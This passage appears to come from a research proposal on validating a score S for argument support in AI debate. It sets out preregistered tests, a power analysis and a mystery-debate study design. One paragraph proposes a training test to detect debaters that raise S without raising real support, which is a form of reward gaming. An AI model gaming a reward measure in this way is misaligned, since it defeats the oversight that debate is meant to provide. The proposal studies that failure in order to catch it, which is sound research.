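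The new debates must not be too carefully selected. *GRASP* (2026) compared a score based on argument structure with votes on online debates, using 1,000 debates for tuning, 250 for validation and 5,717 for the final test. Reserving so many for the final test is good practice, but the researchers used under 9% of the 78,376 debates they started with, mostly because the others had fewer than five votes. They also dropped ties, which are the hardest to call. The results may not hold for obscure or evenly balanced debates.

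Researchers can easily give model judges different opinions by assigning them beliefs, as Carro and colleagues did. Researchers could then fit the equation to judges with one belief and test it on judges with another. Human judges need a separate test, since they may respond differently than models to the same debate.

The training test shows whether the measure still works when it is used as a reward. Developers train debaters to raise S. At intervals during training, researchers repeat the other tests and have people rate the support in each record without knowing its score. The measure has failed if S keeps rising while those ratings and the accuracy of S stay level or fall. A convincing test would reward each debater only for its assigned side, whereas the training experiment by Freedman and colleagues used known answers in the reward.

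### A study that combines four tests

One preregistered experiment could cover forecasting, removing evidence, rewording and finding the truth. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers could keep trying combinations of choices, such as the formula, the prompts and the scoring model, until one succeeded by chance. The researchers would settle these choices on 50 pilot cases and not change them afterwards.

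The main study would use 300 mysteries, each with a known culprit and an innocent suspect. They would be invented so that neither judges nor models could already know the answer. This also keeps judges' priors weak, which reduces the problem described by Westfall and Yarkoni. Two AI debaters would argue each case, speaking in random order. Independent readers would then pick a key item from one side's speeches in each case. Half the items would be evidence and half would be rebuttals, and 150 of the 300 would come from the side accusing the culprit.

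Each of the 300 debates would appear in four versions, with the key item either present or replaced by neutral text, and either A's or B's speeches in technical language. Five people would judge each version, giving 300 × 4 × 5 = 6,000 verdicts. Each person would judge one debate and state a prior in two different ways before reading it.

The test of whether S finds the truth determines how many cases are needed. If S favours the truth in 65% of the cases that judges get wrong, showing that this is better than 50%, with an 80% chance of a significant result, takes about 85 such cases. If the majority of judges is wrong on 30% of the complete records, 300 cases provide about 90, and S would have to be right on at least 55 of them for the result to be significant. Ten judges assess each complete record, five for each placement of the technical language, so any effect of style on the majority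 should roughly cancel out.

In the evidence-removal test, ten judges see each case with the key item and ten see it without. The difference between the two groups varies by chance, with a standard deviation of up to about 22 percentage points. If the real effect also varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, the combined standard deviation is about 30 points per case, and the standard error of the average over 300 cases is about 1.7 points. An average effect must be about 2.8 times this standard error to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant, so the study could detect an average shift of five points.

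Forecasting needs more data than it may seem from the count of 6,000 verdicts, because judges of the same case tend to agree. If they agree 75% of the time and each side wins about half the time, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. Twenty verdicts on one case then provide as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 1.9, independent ones, and the whole study provides as much as about 570. Adding judges would hardly help, since a case can't provide more information than two independent verdicts, however many judges it has.

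If S changed a quarter of the forecasts, the study could reliably detect a gain in accuracy of about six points. Researchers would need more than 2,300 cases to detect a gain as small as the 1.4 points in Han and colleagues' study, with about 11% of forecasts changed. Log loss may be more sensitive than accuracy, but the pilot would have to show by how much.

| Test | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
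|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Log loss with and without S, on unseen cases | 95% interval for the improvement includes zero |
| Removing evidence | Verdicts and S with and without the key item | Verdicts do not shift in the direction that S does |
| Rewording | S(A) with A's or B's speeches in technical language | 95% interval for the change extends beyond 0.02 either way |
| Finding the truth | S on complete records that most judges got wrong | S favours the truth in fewer than 55 of 90 cases |

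Liu and colleagues had to exclude 31 of 400 participants, so the researchers should recruit about 6,500 people. At the same base payment of $4.50, this would cost roughly $29,000 before bonuses and fees. Writing 300 fair mysteries might be harder. Language models could draft them, but people would have to check that the evidence identifies the culprit.

### Reading mixed results

A measure will probably pass some tests and fail others. Cronbach and Meehl offer three explanations for a failed prediction: the score does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. Here, the theory is that judges respond to support.

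If S identifies the correct side but fails to predict verdicts, the theory is more likely to be wrong than the measure, particularly if removing a key item changes S in the right direction but doesn't affect the judges. S would still be valuable for finding debates that judges got wrong. If S predicts verdicts well but can't identify the correct side, that suggests it measures persuasiveness, and much more strongly if rewording also changes S.

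S might instead pass the experiment with deleted evidence but add nothing to the forecast a model gives when asked directly who will win. S would then respond to support, and it could still be worth using because a stated rule lets people see which item decided the score. A measure that passes every test except the training test is suitable for studying debates but not for rewarding debaters. Cronbach and Meehl argue more generally that researchers validate particular inferences from a test rather than the test itself.

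This flexibility also lets a researcher blame the judges for any failed test. Cronbach and Meehl warn developers against concluding that the theory must be wrong whenever it disagrees with their test: "This way lies delusion". The preregistration should therefore state which results would count against S and which would count against the judges. If researchers change the formula or the theory after seeing the results, they need to test the revised version on new debates.
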